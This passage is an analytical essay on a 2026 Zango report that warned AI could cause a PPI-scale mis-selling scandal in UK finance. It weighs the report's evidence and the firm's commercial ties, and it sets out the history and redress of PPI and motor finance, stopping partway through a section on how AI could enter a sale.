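# The Zango report's warning that AI could cause a PPI-scale scandal in UK finance

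## What the Zango report says and how strong its evidence is

Zango is a London start-up that sells artificial intelligence (AI) software to compliance departments at banks and other financial firms. In late April 2026 it published *The Future of AI Governance and Compliance in Financial Services*, a report on how UK and European institutions control the AI they use. In a remark that became a newspaper headline, an unnamed compliance head at a "major UK wealth manager" warned in the report that PPI "could happen in two weeks with AI". PPI is payment protection insurance, which lenders sold with loans and credit cards to cover repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost work. UK banks mis-sold it to millions of people, which means they breached their duties by selling it on misleading information or to people it did not suit.

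Press coverage began on 29 April 2026, and Financial IT's *UK Finance Firms Warn of No Shared AI Governance Standard* (2026) carried Zango's press release that afternoon. The research is based on interviews with 27 senior people in risk, compliance and AI governance at UK and European institutions, and on four roundtables with 60 more practitioners. Contributors came from Santander, Lloyds Banking Group, Standard Chartered, Commerzbank, Monzo, Revolut, Allica Bank, St James's Place, Stripe and Ecommpay. John Glen, a member of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, also took part. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on science and technology in the House of Lords, wrote the foreword. He complained that firms lack "the translation of high-level regulatory principles into day-to-day operational practice", and urged them not to wait for a first big AI scandal to act.

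That release does not mention PPI or contain the words "two weeks". The PPI comparison comes from City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in 'two weeks'*, which quotes several short passages of the report. Other coverage, including Whalen's (2026) *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn*, followed the release closely and so did not mention PPI either. The two-week remark therefore reached the public through one newspaper article, with very little of its context.

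### Regulators, compliance teams and the newer kinds of AI

Two public bodies do most of the regulation of UK finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers, including mis-selling. The Bank of England, the central bank, oversees the stability of the financial system and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, the soundness of individual banks and insurers. A cyber attack that stopped payments across the country would concern the Bank at least as much as the FCA.

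A firm's compliance department checks whether everyone else in the firm follows the regulators' rules. Its staff review new products and advertisements, examine samples of completed sales and report what they find to management. Bankers speak of three lines of defence. The sales and product teams are the first, since they are supposed to follow the rules themselves. Compliance and risk management are the second, and internal audit is the third. Most of the people Zango consulted work in the second line.

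These departments have long dealt with computer models. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), AFME, a trade body for European wholesale banks, put the history of AI and machine learning in finance at nearly seventy years. There are two main kinds of older system. A rule-based system applies conditions that a person wrote, such as a rule to refuse a loan if repayments would exceed a set share of income. A predictive system learns a pattern from past cases and returns a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Either can be wrong or unfair, but its output has a fixed form, and a bank can test the system on a hundred thousand old loan files and count the errors before using it with customers.

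Generative AI produces text or other content. If a customer asks a chatbot whether a policy covers back pain, the answer may change with the wording of the question, with what the customer typed earlier, and sometimes from one attempt to the next. Testers can try many questions but never all of them. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose those steps, and a mistake in one step becomes input to the next. *Everything, Everywhere is Compliance*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an agent that pulls data, cross-checks databases, flags exceptions and files a report, where earlier software helped with one step at a time.

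### The argument as six premises

Put in order, the reasoning that Zango and its contributors offer runs as follows.

1. Firms cannot fully validate the outputs of generative and agentic systems in advance, because those outputs depend on context.
2. Business and technology teams deploy AI much faster than risk and compliance teams can oversee it. Several institutions could not identify all the AI tools in use across their own organisations.
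3. Traditional compliance monitoring does not pick up the unintended outcomes that AI produces. City AM quotes the report's word for this, a "mismatch".
4. Harm can therefore "compound significantly before anything visibly goes wrong", and can build up far faster than it did with PPI.
5. UK firms have no shared, practical standard for governing AI. Each solves the same problems alone, and the quality of controls varies from firm to firm.
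6. A standard that practitioners write with regulators' involvement, on the model of existing industry guidance against money laundering, would help.

The press release contains premises 1, 2, 5 and 6. The comparison with PPI depends on premises 3 and 4, which come from City AM's quotations.

Premise 1 is true but proves little on its own. In a statement that Whalen quotes, Dean Nash, a senior lawyer at Santander who advises Zango, said that the new systems exercise judgement, that their answers vary with the context, and that they "cannot be fully tested in advance". All of that also holds for a human salesperson. Banks have never been able to validate everything a branch employee might tell a customer, and people sold PPI. Firms manage staff through training, scripts, supervision and spot checks. Nash is better read as describing a mismatch of controls, in which firms have put systems that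 behave somewhat like staff under procedures designed for software, where a test before launch could settle most questions.

Premises 1 to 3, if true, give a reason to expect a long detection lag, meaning the time between the first harmful sale and the moment when someone able to stop it recognises the pattern. A long lag increases the harm but does not make it happen faster. To show that AI would speed up the harm, the argument also needs to establish how many customers a faulty system reaches in a day and how much each of them loses. The passages in City AM include no figures for either, and contain only the assertion that "AI significantly compresses that timeline."

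The last two premises are independent of the first four. A reader could accept that AI might mis-sell quickly and still doubt that shared guidance would prevent it. A reader could also doubt the two-week scandal but want the guidance for other reasons, such as sparing 50 firms from each writing their own version of the same policy.

City AM writes of a "capability gap", the release of an "oversight gap" and Nash of an "accountability gap". These terms could refer to three different shortfalls: missing rules, missing practical guidance on applying them, or missing capability inside firms. Zango's complaint is about guidance and capability. Clement-Jones accepts the existing principles and asks for them to be translated into practice, and the firms that could not list their own AI tools lack a capability that a new rule alone would not give them. Willem Wellinghoff, chief compliance officer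 at the payments company Ecommpay, argued against waiting for legislation. *UK financial firms lack shared AI governance standard* (Salivio, 2026) quotes him as saying that laws would saddle the industry with "static frameworks" and that firms should be "the architects of our own compliance".

### What "two weeks" means

The compliance head meant that an AI scandal could run its course in a fortnight, not that one was a fortnight away in April 2026, though City AM's headline can be read either way. In the article, the remark comes after a line about AI compressing the timeline, which follows several leaders' description of PPI as a "mis-selling problem that built up over years". The speaker was comparing how long the two scandals would last, so the months that have passed since April without an AI scandal do not refute the remark.

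Even on the right reading, the remark doesn't specify what would happen within the two weeks. The PPI affair included the sales, the slow discovery that they were improper, and the redress, which is the money a firm pays to put customers back where they would have been without its wrongdoing. Firms could not complete redress for millions of people in two weeks, so the remark most sensibly means that harmful sales or decisions could pile up in that time, with discovery and payment to follow.

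The remark also has no probability attached. "Could happen" is compatible with odds of one in three or one in ten thousand. City AM reports that multiple leaders brought up PPI, but it attributes the two-week figure to one person. It quotes no calculation behind the figure and no description of the product, system or number of customers the speaker had in mind. "Two weeks" reads like a figure of speech for "very quickly", and it would be unfair to the speaker to treat it as a forecast.

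### Mythos and the $579 billion

Two other alarms surrounded the report in the press, and neither is about mis-selling.

The first was Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in IT systems. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and at first let only a small group of businesses use it, including Apple and Microsoft. City AM reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, discussed the model with the heads of Wall Street firms at an urgent meeting. In Britain, the Bank of England was preparing to convene the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre. Zango's release opened with this news, and some editors then took the cyber threat for the main subject. Sims, for example, ran much the same text under the headline *UK finance firms issue warning over cyber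 threat*.

The release links Mythos to mis-selling only weakly, by saying that inconsistent controls create gaps that others can exploit "at scale". Mythos worried regulators because an outsider might use such a model to break into a bank. In a mis-selling scandal, the firm's own system, working as installed, sells customers the wrong products. Patching software and treating customers well each address only one of these risks. A complete list of the AI tools in use would help against both, but they have little else in common.

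The second warning was about fraud. "Criminal organisations are already exploiting that gap," the release states. As evidence, it cites global fraud losses of $579 billion in 2025 and 90 per cent of financial professionals reporting more AI-enabled attacks. It gives no source for either figure, but both come from Nasdaq Verafin's *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026). Verafin, part of the stock exchange operator Nasdaq, sells anti-fraud software to more than 2,750 institutions by its own count. It published the figures on 11 March 2026, seven weeks before Zango's report.

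The $579.4 billion is a modelled estimate. The research firm Celent, working with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, collected more than 500 estimates from governments, police forces, companies and the press, extrapolated from them to countries without data, and reconciled the result with global totals. Bank fraud, in which a criminal moves money without the customer's consent, makes up $517.4 billion of the total. Scams, in which a criminal tricks the victim into paying, make up the other $62.0 billion. The category closest to the cyber threat, which covers phishing, data breaches and the impersonation of business contacts by email, accounts for $14.3 billion. The UK's share is $43.3 billion, while China and the United States each account for about a third of the total.

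None of this measures what AI contributed. Celent scaled up some older data sets to 2025 to allow for economic growth and "technological advances that abet financial crime", so part of the effect of technology in the model is an assumption. According to Payments Dive, Colin Parsons, Verafin's head of fraud product strategy, said of AI's role, "It's hard to put a number on it," though he sees AI in everything that fraudsters do from day to day.

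The 90 per cent figure has a narrower base than the release suggests. Celent surveyed 505 specialists in fighting financial crime, at institutions around the world with at least $10 billion in assets, and asked whether AI-driven fraud attacks had increased over two years. The smallest increase they could choose was "up to 20% more", so the 90 per cent includes respondents who had noticed slightly more attacks as well as those who had seen them double.

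Nasdaq Verafin's fraud figures do not support the PPI argument, because they do not measure mis-selling. They count losses caused by criminals who get into accounts or deceive people as a third party, and leave out losses caused by an authorised bank selling its own customer an unsuitable policy. They therefore cannot show how much British firms' AI systems mis-sold in 2025. Nor do they show that criminals got in through weak AI governance, as the release implies, since fraudsters can use AI against a bank that has none.

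### Who made the report and what they stood to gain

Ritesh Singhania and Shashank Agarwal founded Zango in 2024. Its AI agents track changes in regulation, look for gaps between the rules and a firm's policies, and review marketing and new products against regulatory requirements. The company raised $4.8 million in 2025, according to its Business Wire announcement, *Zango AI Emerges From Stealth, Raising $4.8m to Revolutionise Financial Compliance Systems*. Zango sells to compliance teams, so it benefits from a report that finds those teams overwhelmed and compares the danger to the costliest mis-selling affair in British banking.

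Three of the contributing banks had connections with Zango before the report came out.

| Institution | Connection with Zango | Part in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Monzo | Zango said in 2025 that it was "gaining traction" with digital banks including Monzo | Supplied a contributor |
| Allica Bank | Its chief executive, Richard Davies, invested in the 2025 funding round | Supplied a contributor |
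| Santander | Dean Nash, global chief operating officer for its legal department, sits on Zango's advisory board | Supplied a contributor; Nash helped to shape the research |

Some of these ties matter more than others. "Gaining traction" is sales language that could mean anything from a trial to a full contract. The same announcement says that Novobanco, a Portuguese bank, actively uses the product, but doesn't say this about Monzo. Davies invested personally, and nothing suggests that he chose what Allica's contributor said. Nash's tie matters most because he had a key role in shaping the research, according to the announcement of his appointment in FF News' *New Cross-industry Research on the Future of AI Governance in Financial Services* (2026), and then became one of the main people interpreting it in the press. Zango did not hide his connection, and the release calls him an adviser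 to the company.

The remedy the report proposes also resembles Zango's product. Nash says that risk management should now consist of "continuous, real-time guardrails", and a year earlier Zango had promised customers that compliance would become "a continuous, always-on process". Nash may well be right, and someone with that view would naturally join the board of a company building such a system. But a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the diagnosis led to the remedy or the other way round.

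Zango's marketing is in tension with premise 1, that nobody can fully validate a generative system's outputs in advance. Inc42's *Can This Bengaluru Startup Crack India’s Compliance Conundrum With AI?* describes how the company builds its agents by adapting existing large language models, chiefly Google's Gemini, which are generative systems. Yet in 2025 Singhania told customers that Zango pairs its agents with human reviewers "to ensure 100% accuracy". If human review could do that, a bank's own chatbot would need little more than the same arrangement, and premise 1 would lose most of its force. The report's account of the technology is more believable than Singhania's claim.

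Zango has commercial reasons both to raise alarm about AI and to limit it. It sells AI to cautious institutions, so it would lose business if its report frightened banks away from AI altogether. The report's message is roughly the one that suits the company best, which is that AI is coming, that it is risky, and that firms can manage the risk with proper tools and a common standard.

### What these interviews can establish

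The report has considerable strengths. Its contributors hold senior posts at firms that together serve tens of millions of customers, and most have no known tie to Zango. The company described its research partners as independent and affiliated with the universities of Oxford and Glasgow. However, its announcement did not name them, and their affiliations do not mean that either university reviewed the findings. Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website that pointed out Zango's commercial interest, still described the report as more credible than a typical vendor survey because of its contributors and structured interviews.

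Practitioners also see failures before outsiders do. A compliance officer may learn weeks or months before a regulator, journalist or academic that a chatbot has been giving bad answers, and may never say so in public. Anonymity helps practitioners share what they know. Regulators also rely on people in similar posts. According to the Bank of England, members of the AI Consortium, a forum through which the Bank and the FCA gather views on AI, include the head of responsible AI at Lloyds and the chief risk officer of Allica.

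The interviews are good evidence that some problems exist. People at several institutions admitted that they cannot list all the AI tools their colleagues use, which is credible because the admission is embarrassing and they gain little by inventing it. It is unclear how common the problem is, since "several" out of an unstated number of institutions could mean a tenth of the industry or most of it. People who agree to discuss AI governance with a company that sells AI governance tools are also likely to be more worried about it than their peers.

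Other researchers have acknowledged this limitation. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is broadly similar in design to Zango's report. Its researchers held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and conducted 60 interviews. They stated that most roundtable participants worked in stewardship, the part of an investment firm that engages with companies whose shares it holds, and mainly on listed shares. They warned that the report was weighted towards those areas as a result.

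Evidence from outside the interviews gives premise 2 some support. In a survey published in September by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), 34 per cent of UK financial firms said they had fully integrated AI into their operations, and another 44 per cent said they had many AI systems embedded. 24 per cent reported insufficient controls against unauthorised access or corruption. That is a security weakness, however, and a firm with excellent security could still fail to notice a chatbot recommending the wrong policy. EY also sells advice on such matters, which gives it a commercial interest in the findings.

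The FCA's evidence is better, because the FCA supervises these firms and doesn't sell them software. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its testing schemes. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarised the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. These findings are close to what Zango's interviewees had described six months earlier, and they make premises 2 and 3 much more secure.

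Some evidence from the speaker's own part of the industry points the other way. The consultancy Kroll found that many UK investment and wealth management firms had "PoC paralysis" (PoC stands for proof of concept), meaning that they run trials of AI but hesitate to deploy it. A system that stays in trials cannot mis-sell to the public. Wealth managers may be slower than digital banks, and the compliance head may have been thinking of the whole industry. Still, the compliance head probably had little chance to watch AI advise large numbers of retail customers, and the remark about two weeks was more likely about what might happen than about something already under way.

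The two-week figure is therefore a different kind of evidence from the missing inventories. Compliance officers can know that a firm has lost track of its AI tools, but in April 2026 they could not know from experience how quickly an AI system would cause a scandal on the scale of PPI, because no AI system had caused one. An experienced compliance officer's hunch is worth hearing, and this one may prove correct, but testing it requires data on how many customers a faulty system could reach in a day, how often it would sell them the wrong product, how much each would lose, and how long it would run before somebody switched it off.

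## What PPI was and what a scandal of its size would mean

In the two-week remark, the compliance head did not say which feature of PPI would recur. The scandal involved a particular kind of wrongdoing, millions of customers and most of the large high-street banks, and it cost more than £38 billion. A new scandal could match it in one of these respects and fall far short in the others.

### What counts as mis-selling

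A sale counts as mis-selling only if the seller breached a duty, by giving misleading information or by selling a product to someone it did not suit. In 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, described mis-selling more loosely as "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers", a phrase that the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, repeated in *Financial services mis-selling* (2016). Taken literally, that would cover almost anything a bank does badly. The narrower definition is more useful for judging Zango's argument, because AI could go wrong in a bank in many ways and only some of them would resemble PPI.

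Mis-selling is a fault in how an authorised firm, or someone acting for it, sells a product. If a customer puts £10,000 into a share fund after an adviser has explained that its value can fall, and the market then drops by a third, the fund has performed badly but was not mis-sold. An adviser who sells the same fund to a cautious pensioner by falsely saying it is safe has mis-sold it even if the market rises, although the pensioner may then have no loss to claim for. A bank that collects a loan repayment twice has made an operational error, because the fault is in how it runs the account. A criminal who poses as a bank and sells someone a bond that does not exist is an outsider committing fraud.

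Undisclosed commission is harder to classify. A broker arranged a loan for a Mrs Plevin from the lender Paragon Personal Finance and sold her PPI with it for a premium of £5,780. According to the Supreme Court's judgment, the broker and the lender kept 71.8 per cent of the premium as commission, and nobody told her how much they were taking. In November 2014 the court ruled that this nondisclosure made the lender's relationship with her unfair under the Consumer Credit Act 1974.

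A person in Mrs Plevin's position might have wanted the cover, understood it and been eligible to claim, and still have paid more than three times what the insurer received. The insurance sales rules of the time did not require the lender to disclose its commission. In *Payment protection insurance complaints* (2017), the FCA therefore treated mis-selling and undisclosed commission as separate wrongs. It told firms to write to people whose mis-selling complaints they had rejected, so that those people could complain again about commission. If a firm upheld the mis-selling complaint, it did not have to consider commission. On the narrow definition of mis-selling, a firm that concealed an unfair price, as in a Plevin case, mis-sold the policy only if the seller also misled the customer about the cover or sold it to someone it did not suit.

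### How PPI worked and went wrong

The idea behind PPI was reasonable, and some borrowers needed the cover. Lenders or brokers usually sold it in the same conversation as the loan, in a branch, over the telephone or in a car showroom.

The FCA's *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* (2014) divides the policies into three main types. About 48 per cent were single-premium policies on unsecured loans, about 36 per cent covered credit cards, and about 15 per cent were regular-premium policies on loans or mortgages. On a credit card, the monthly premium was a percentage of the outstanding balance.

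With a single-premium policy, the lender charged for the whole term's cover at the start and added the charge to the debt. Suppose a customer borrowed £10,000 over five years at 10 per cent interest and the lender added a £2,000 premium, bringing the debt to £12,000. The insurance added about £42 to each monthly repayment and cost about £2,550 in all, including £550 in interest. A customer who looked only at the monthly repayment could easily miss how much of it paid for insurance.

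Many customers then found the cover of little use because the policies had detailed eligibility rules, exclusions and limits on benefits. Retired customers, for example, had no use for unemployment cover, and people with existing medical conditions often could not claim for them. A salesperson could have discovered this by asking a few questions before the sale. According to the FCA, too many firms failed to check that the policy suited the customer or to give a balanced account of its advantages and drawbacks.

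Lenders profited from PPI even when customers did not benefit. They took commission from the premium, as Mrs Plevin's lender did, and many also had profit-share arrangements with the insurer. After a fixed period, the insurer gave these lenders part of the premium money it had not spent on claims, so they earned more when fewer customers claimed successfully. Firms also set sales targets for their staff and paid bonuses for meeting them.

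Sales grew quickly through the 1990s and peaked in 2004. Firms sold about 45 million policies between 1990 and 2010, and customers paid £44 billion in premiums for them.

### From the first warnings to the 2019 deadline

Until the FSA took over on 14 January 2005, a voluntary industry code and the general law governed insurance sales. By then, firms had made about two thirds of all PPI sales. The FSA knew from the start that there might be problems with PPI but believed its new rules would deal with them. Later that year it reviewed how firms were selling PPI and found significant shortcomings at many of them.

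In September 2005 the charity Citizens Advice also complained, using a formal procedure called a super-complaint, which lets certain consumer bodies demand a response from the competition authorities about a whole market. The Office of Fair Trading studied the market and referred it to the Competition Commission on 7 February 2007, according to the government's case page, *Payment protection insurance (PPI) market investigation reference (OFT)*. In provisional findings published in June 2008, the Commission said that lenders faced little or no competition when they sold PPI to their own borrowers, and that customers appeared to be paying over £1.4 billion a year too much (Alcock, 2008, *Borrowers overcharged £1.4bn a year for loan insurance*).

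Meanwhile the FSA sent mystery shoppers into firms, published three more sets of mostly disappointing results, and took action against 28 firms and seven individuals, but sales continued. The industry did not agree to stop selling single-premium policies until early 2009, just ahead of a ban. The Competition Commission's *PPI — Final report* (2009), published on 29 January, announced that lenders would be barred from selling PPI during the sale of a loan or for seven days afterwards. The Competition Appeal Tribunal sent that measure back for further work, and the Commission had to issue a second report, *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010), in October 2010.

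By then the dispute was mainly about compensation. In August 2010 the FSA introduced stricter requirements for handling PPI complaints. The British Bankers' Association and a lender, Nemo Personal Finance, asked the High Court to overturn them, and many firms put complaints on hold while they waited for the ruling. Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge on 20 April 2011, and neither challenger appealed.

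The larger firms at first cleared the backlog by paying most complainants without examining their cases. In 2012 they began to judge each complaint on its merits, and the share they upheld fell from over 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. Many of the rejections were unsound. Under pressure from the FCA, firms later agreed to look again at 2.5 million complaints they had rejected or might have underpaid.

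The Plevin ruling in 2014 allowed a new set of claims when firms hoped the matter was ending. After two consultations, the FCA set a final deadline of 29 August 2019 and advertised it for two years. Customers made 8.9 million complaints in the last 14 months. By 2020, according to the FCA, firms had received over 32.4 million complaints and paid more than £38 billion in redress. City AM used that total when it reported Zango's warning.

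PPI mis-selling was a known problem after 2005, although it is often remembered as a scandal that nobody noticed. The detection lag, meaning the time from the first large-scale sales to when a regulator with the power to fine recognised the pattern, was up to 15 years. Firms then kept selling single-premium policies for more than three years after the FSA's first review. If two thirds of the 45 million sales came before January 2005, about 15 million came afterwards. Not all of those were mis-sold, but faster action could have prevented a good part of the harm. The FSA later conceded that "stronger action sooner could have limited the growth of the problem", a statement quoted by a parliamentary inquiry into mis-selling. Earlier discovery would have helped far less if the response had still taken years.

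### How firms calculated redress

When calculating redress for a mis-sold PPI policy, a firm normally assumed that the customer would not have bought the policy if treated properly, so it refunded the premiums. If it had added a single premium to a loan, it also refunded the interest the customer had paid on that premium, which the FCA calls historic interest. To compensate the customer for having gone without the money, it then added simple interest on each payment from the date the customer made it to the date of redress, at 8 per cent a year under the FCA's complaint-handling rules.

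In the example of the £2,000 premium, the customer paid about £2,550 over five years. If the firm had refunded the customer on the day the loan ended, it would have owed roughly £3,050, including about £500 in simple interest. If it had waited another ten years, it would have owed about £5,090. Each year of delay added around £200 to the cost of that one policy. At 8 per cent, the added interest exceeds the original refund after twelve and a half years. Many complaints took longer than that to arrive, and customers were still complaining in 2019 about policies from the 1990s.

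Interest helps explain how the redress came so close to the £44 billion customers had paid in premiums, even though many buyers never claimed and some had no valid complaint. Typical payouts were about £2,000 for a mis-sale and £740 for a Plevin-type unfair relationship, according to figures that MPA, a mortgage trade magazine, took from the FCA's final report. The average premium was slightly under £1,000, but payouts and premiums are not strictly comparable, since one complaint could cover several policies and the more expensive policies attracted more complaints. Plevin payments were smaller because the FCA's rules generally required firms to refund only the part of their commission and profit share that exceeded half of the premium, plus interest.

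Many customers used claims management companies, which pursue complaints for a share of the proceeds. The National Audit Office estimated that these companies received between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the £22.2 billion that firms paid in compensation between April 2011 and November 2015. Anyone could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but many people paid for help, partly because the banks handled complaints poorly. In the second half of 2011, the ombudsman overturned 88 per cent of the firms' decisions that reached it.

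### Why it happened

No single cause explains PPI. The evidence from regulators and auditors supports nine.

1. Lenders sold the insurance together with the loan, when customers were thinking mainly about whether they could borrow. InsureReinsure, a legal blog, summarised the Competition Commission's finding that many customers did not know they could buy PPI elsewhere, and that few of those who knew shopped around.
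2. Weak competition let lenders charge high prices. They could charge more at the point of sale than rival insurers did and still keep the business.
3. Single premiums obscured the cost by merging it with the debt. In 2014 the larger firms were upholding about 85 per cent of complaints about single-premium policies, against about 50 per cent for regular-premium policies on mortgages. The underlying insurance was similar, so the way firms priced and sold it seems to have mattered a great deal.
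4. The terms were complicated. Customers could not easily judge whether the exclusions applied to them, and relied on a seller who wanted the sale.
5. Selling PPI paid better than stopping. The FCA concluded in hindsight that sellers' profits were so large that warnings and fines did not change their behaviour. Redress eventually cost them far more. Between April 2013 and October 2015 the FCA's fines for mis-selling of all kinds came to £298 million, barely more than one per cent of what firms paid PPI customers between 2011 and 2015.
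6. Staff earned money by selling. The trouble with such schemes outlasted PPI, for in 2013 the FCA fined Lloyds Bank £28 million over weak controls on bonuses for selling investment and protection products.
7. Firms' own controls failed. The National Audit Office listed poor internal governance and product design among the things that let mis-selling continue, together with pressure on managers to meet short-term sales targets.
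8. Customers seldom discovered the problem for themselves. People who stayed healthy and employed had no reason to read the exclusions, and some did not know they had a policy. Before the 2019 deadline, people made 46.7 million enquiries simply to check.
9. Regulators were slow. For most of the period a voluntary code applied, and the FSA then spent four years on reviews and fines before sales of the worst policies stopped.

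Incentives are particularly important here because the PPI scandal was not an accident. In the National Audit Office's view, many firms seem to have calculated that they would gain more from mis-selling than they would later lose to redress and fines. A computer fault that nobody wanted or profited from would be a different kind of failure, even if it harmed as many people.

### Three meanings of "PPI-scale"

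A scandal could be PPI-scale in its total cost, in the number of people it harms, or in how far it spreads across the industry. It could match PPI on one of these measures but not the others. If a bank's AI system overcharged 12 million customers by £50 each, the number of people harmed would rival PPI, but the loss would be £600 million at a single firm. If 40 firms bought the same faulty system and each used it with a few hundred customers, the fault would spread across the industry but harm relatively few people. City AM printed the £38 billion figure close to the two-week remark, which may lead readers to think of total cost, the hardest of the three to match.

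Motor finance is the largest British redress case since PPI. Many car buyers borrow through the dealer, who acts as a broker and receives commission from the lender. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could adjust the customer's interest rate and earn more by raising it. Lenders and dealers often did not tell customers this. The FCA banned such arrangements on 28 January 2021, according to a chronology by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. In August 2025, the Supreme Court found an unfair relationship in one customer's case, Johnson. Strictly, this is closer to Plevin than to mis-selling, because the loan itself may have suited the customer.

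On 30 March 2026 the FCA confirmed an industry-wide compensation scheme for motor finance agreements that customers took out between April 2007 and November 2024. It covers undisclosed discretionary commission, very high commission, and some contracts that gave one lender exclusive or first access to the dealer's customers. About 12.1 million agreements are eligible. The FCA expects customers to claim on three quarters of them and lenders to pay £7.5 billion, plus £1.6 billion in administrative and other costs.

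Most customers would receive the average of the commission and an estimate of their loss, plus interest. For agreements from April 2014, the FCA estimates the loss by cutting the annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan, by 17 per cent, so a 10 per cent APR becomes 8.3 per cent. On a £10,000 loan repaid in equal instalments over four years, the difference is about £360. If the dealer had received £900 in commission, the customer would get about £630 before interest. For earlier agreements the FCA uses a reduction of 21 per cent. Lenders hold less data from those years, so the FCA chose the midpoint between 17 per cent and 26 per cent, the reduction that would on average repay the whole commission.

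| Measure | PPI | Motor finance |
|---|---|---|
| Redress | More than £38 billion by 2020 | £7.5 billion expected |
| Typical payment | About £2,000 for a mis-sale | Mean of £829, median of £661 |
| Reach | More than 12 million customers by November 2015 | 12.1 million eligible agreements |
| Spread | Six large firms received about 80 per cent of complaints | Banks bear 57 per cent of the cost, carmakers' own finance companies 42 per cent |

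The expected redress for motor finance is about a fifth of PPI's, so it is not PPI-scale in total cost. The share is slightly smaller after inflation, because firms paid most of the PPI money years earlier. Even if every eligible customer claimed, the FCA estimates that motor finance redress would be only £10 billion.

The two scandals are much closer in the number of people affected. Wired-Gov's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling* (2016) reported that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee put the number of people mis-sold PPI at more than 12 million. That is almost the same as the number of eligible car loans, but the comparison overstates the scale of motor finance relative to PPI. One person may have had several car loans over 17 years. The PPI count also dates from before the rush to meet the deadline, and total complaints roughly doubled between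 late 2015 and 2020. Motor finance probably harmed fewer people than PPI, though still several million.

The misconduct in motor finance was also industry-wide. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) estimates that lenders inadequately disclosed discretionary commission in about 34 per cent of some 31 million agreements. Many firms sold PPI too, but six received most of the complaints about it. An industry-wide scandal in British retail finance may therefore require little more than half a dozen large banks following the same practice.

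The final bill for motor finance is still uncertain. Three lenders and the campaign group Consumer Voice challenged the scheme in the spring, and in July the Upper Tribunal suspended parts of it on terms they had agreed with the FCA, according to updates in the FCA's *PS26/3* (2026). Lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation under the suspended rules. Norman (2026), in *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*, reported lenders' accusation that the regulator "worked backwards" to justify the redress. Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027* reports that the tribunal postponed the hearing to allow expert evidence and to make the FCA disclose more about its calculations.

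In late November 2026 the FCA announced that it had misclassified some of the loan agreements behind the 17 per cent figure. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) reports that correcting this could move the figure by less than one percentage point in either direction and change the average payment by less than £10. Even £10 on every eligible agreement would total only about £120 million. The FCA also asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*).

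Delay may cost more than the original error. The tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027, six years after the FCA banned discretionary commission. Interest on motor finance redress is the Bank of England's base rate plus one percentage point, with a minimum of 3 per cent, so it builds up more slowly than it did on PPI. But the FCA calculated that moving its model's end date from December 2026 to December 2027 would add about £0.3 billion to the redress if every eligible customer claimed.

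## How an AI system could mis-sell financial products

Much PPI mis-selling happened in conversations where sellers asked too few questions or made the cover sound better than it was. AI systems now handle some of the conversations that bank staff used to have, so the same failures can happen without a human seller. Whether a failure counts as mis-selling depends on which part of the sale the system handles and what the firm owes the customer at that point.

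### Where AI enters a sale

A bank that wants to sell an investment fund to its savers first chooses whom to approach, and a predictive model can pick out customers whose records resemble those of earlier buyers. The bank then checks that the customer is eligible. A chatbot may explain the charges and risks, and a person or a system recommends the fund. For a loan or an insurance policy, another model may set the price. After the sale, AI can answer questions, sort complaints and draft replies to them.

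An early error may not harm anyone if a later step catches it. For example, if the marketing model targets someone with heavy debts, a good eligibility check still prevents the sale. The risk is greater when a single system handles several steps, because a fact it gets wrong at the start then affects the explanation, the recommendation and the purchase.

British banks were ahead of their European rivals in testing AI agents on customer-facing tasks, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). NatWest, for example, was testing agents to investigate and analyse complaints. The consultancy PwC lists four customer-facing uses that firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025: handling complaints, helping people decide how to spend and save, supporting financial advice, and resolving debts.

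The FCA then commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effects on retail finance. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the review's main message is that AI is shifting from a back-office tool to a more autonomous part of delivering regulated services. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FCA saw firms moving from experimenting with agents to using them in practice. The FCA was most concerned about agents that do more than give information, such as those that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

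### Information, targeted support and advice

A UK firm's duties depend on how close it comes to telling a customer what to do. A bank that explains how an individual savings account (ISA) shelters gains from tax is giving information. If it looks at a customer's income, debts and plans and then recommends moving £8,000 into a particular fund, it is giving regulated advice and must take care that the fund suits that person. Such advice is expensive. It reaches only about 9 per cent of UK adults, according to the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the government's website in July.

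Since 6 April 2026, targeted support has been available as a category between guidance and advice for decisions about pensions and investments. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million people, and targeted support lets authorised firms make suggestions to groups of them. Under the FCA Handbook's *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026), a firm defines a "consumer segment", a group of people with a shared need and, where relevant, shared characteristics, and then prepares a single suggestion for the whole segment.

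For example, a bank might select customers who have more than £20,000 in cash and no investments, and exclude anyone with credit card debt or plans to buy a home soon. Everyone left would get the same suggestion, perhaps to put some of the cash into a diversified fund. The bank has to be satisfied that the fund suits a person with those characteristics. It does not have to examine each customer's whole situation, but it must tell them that it has not.

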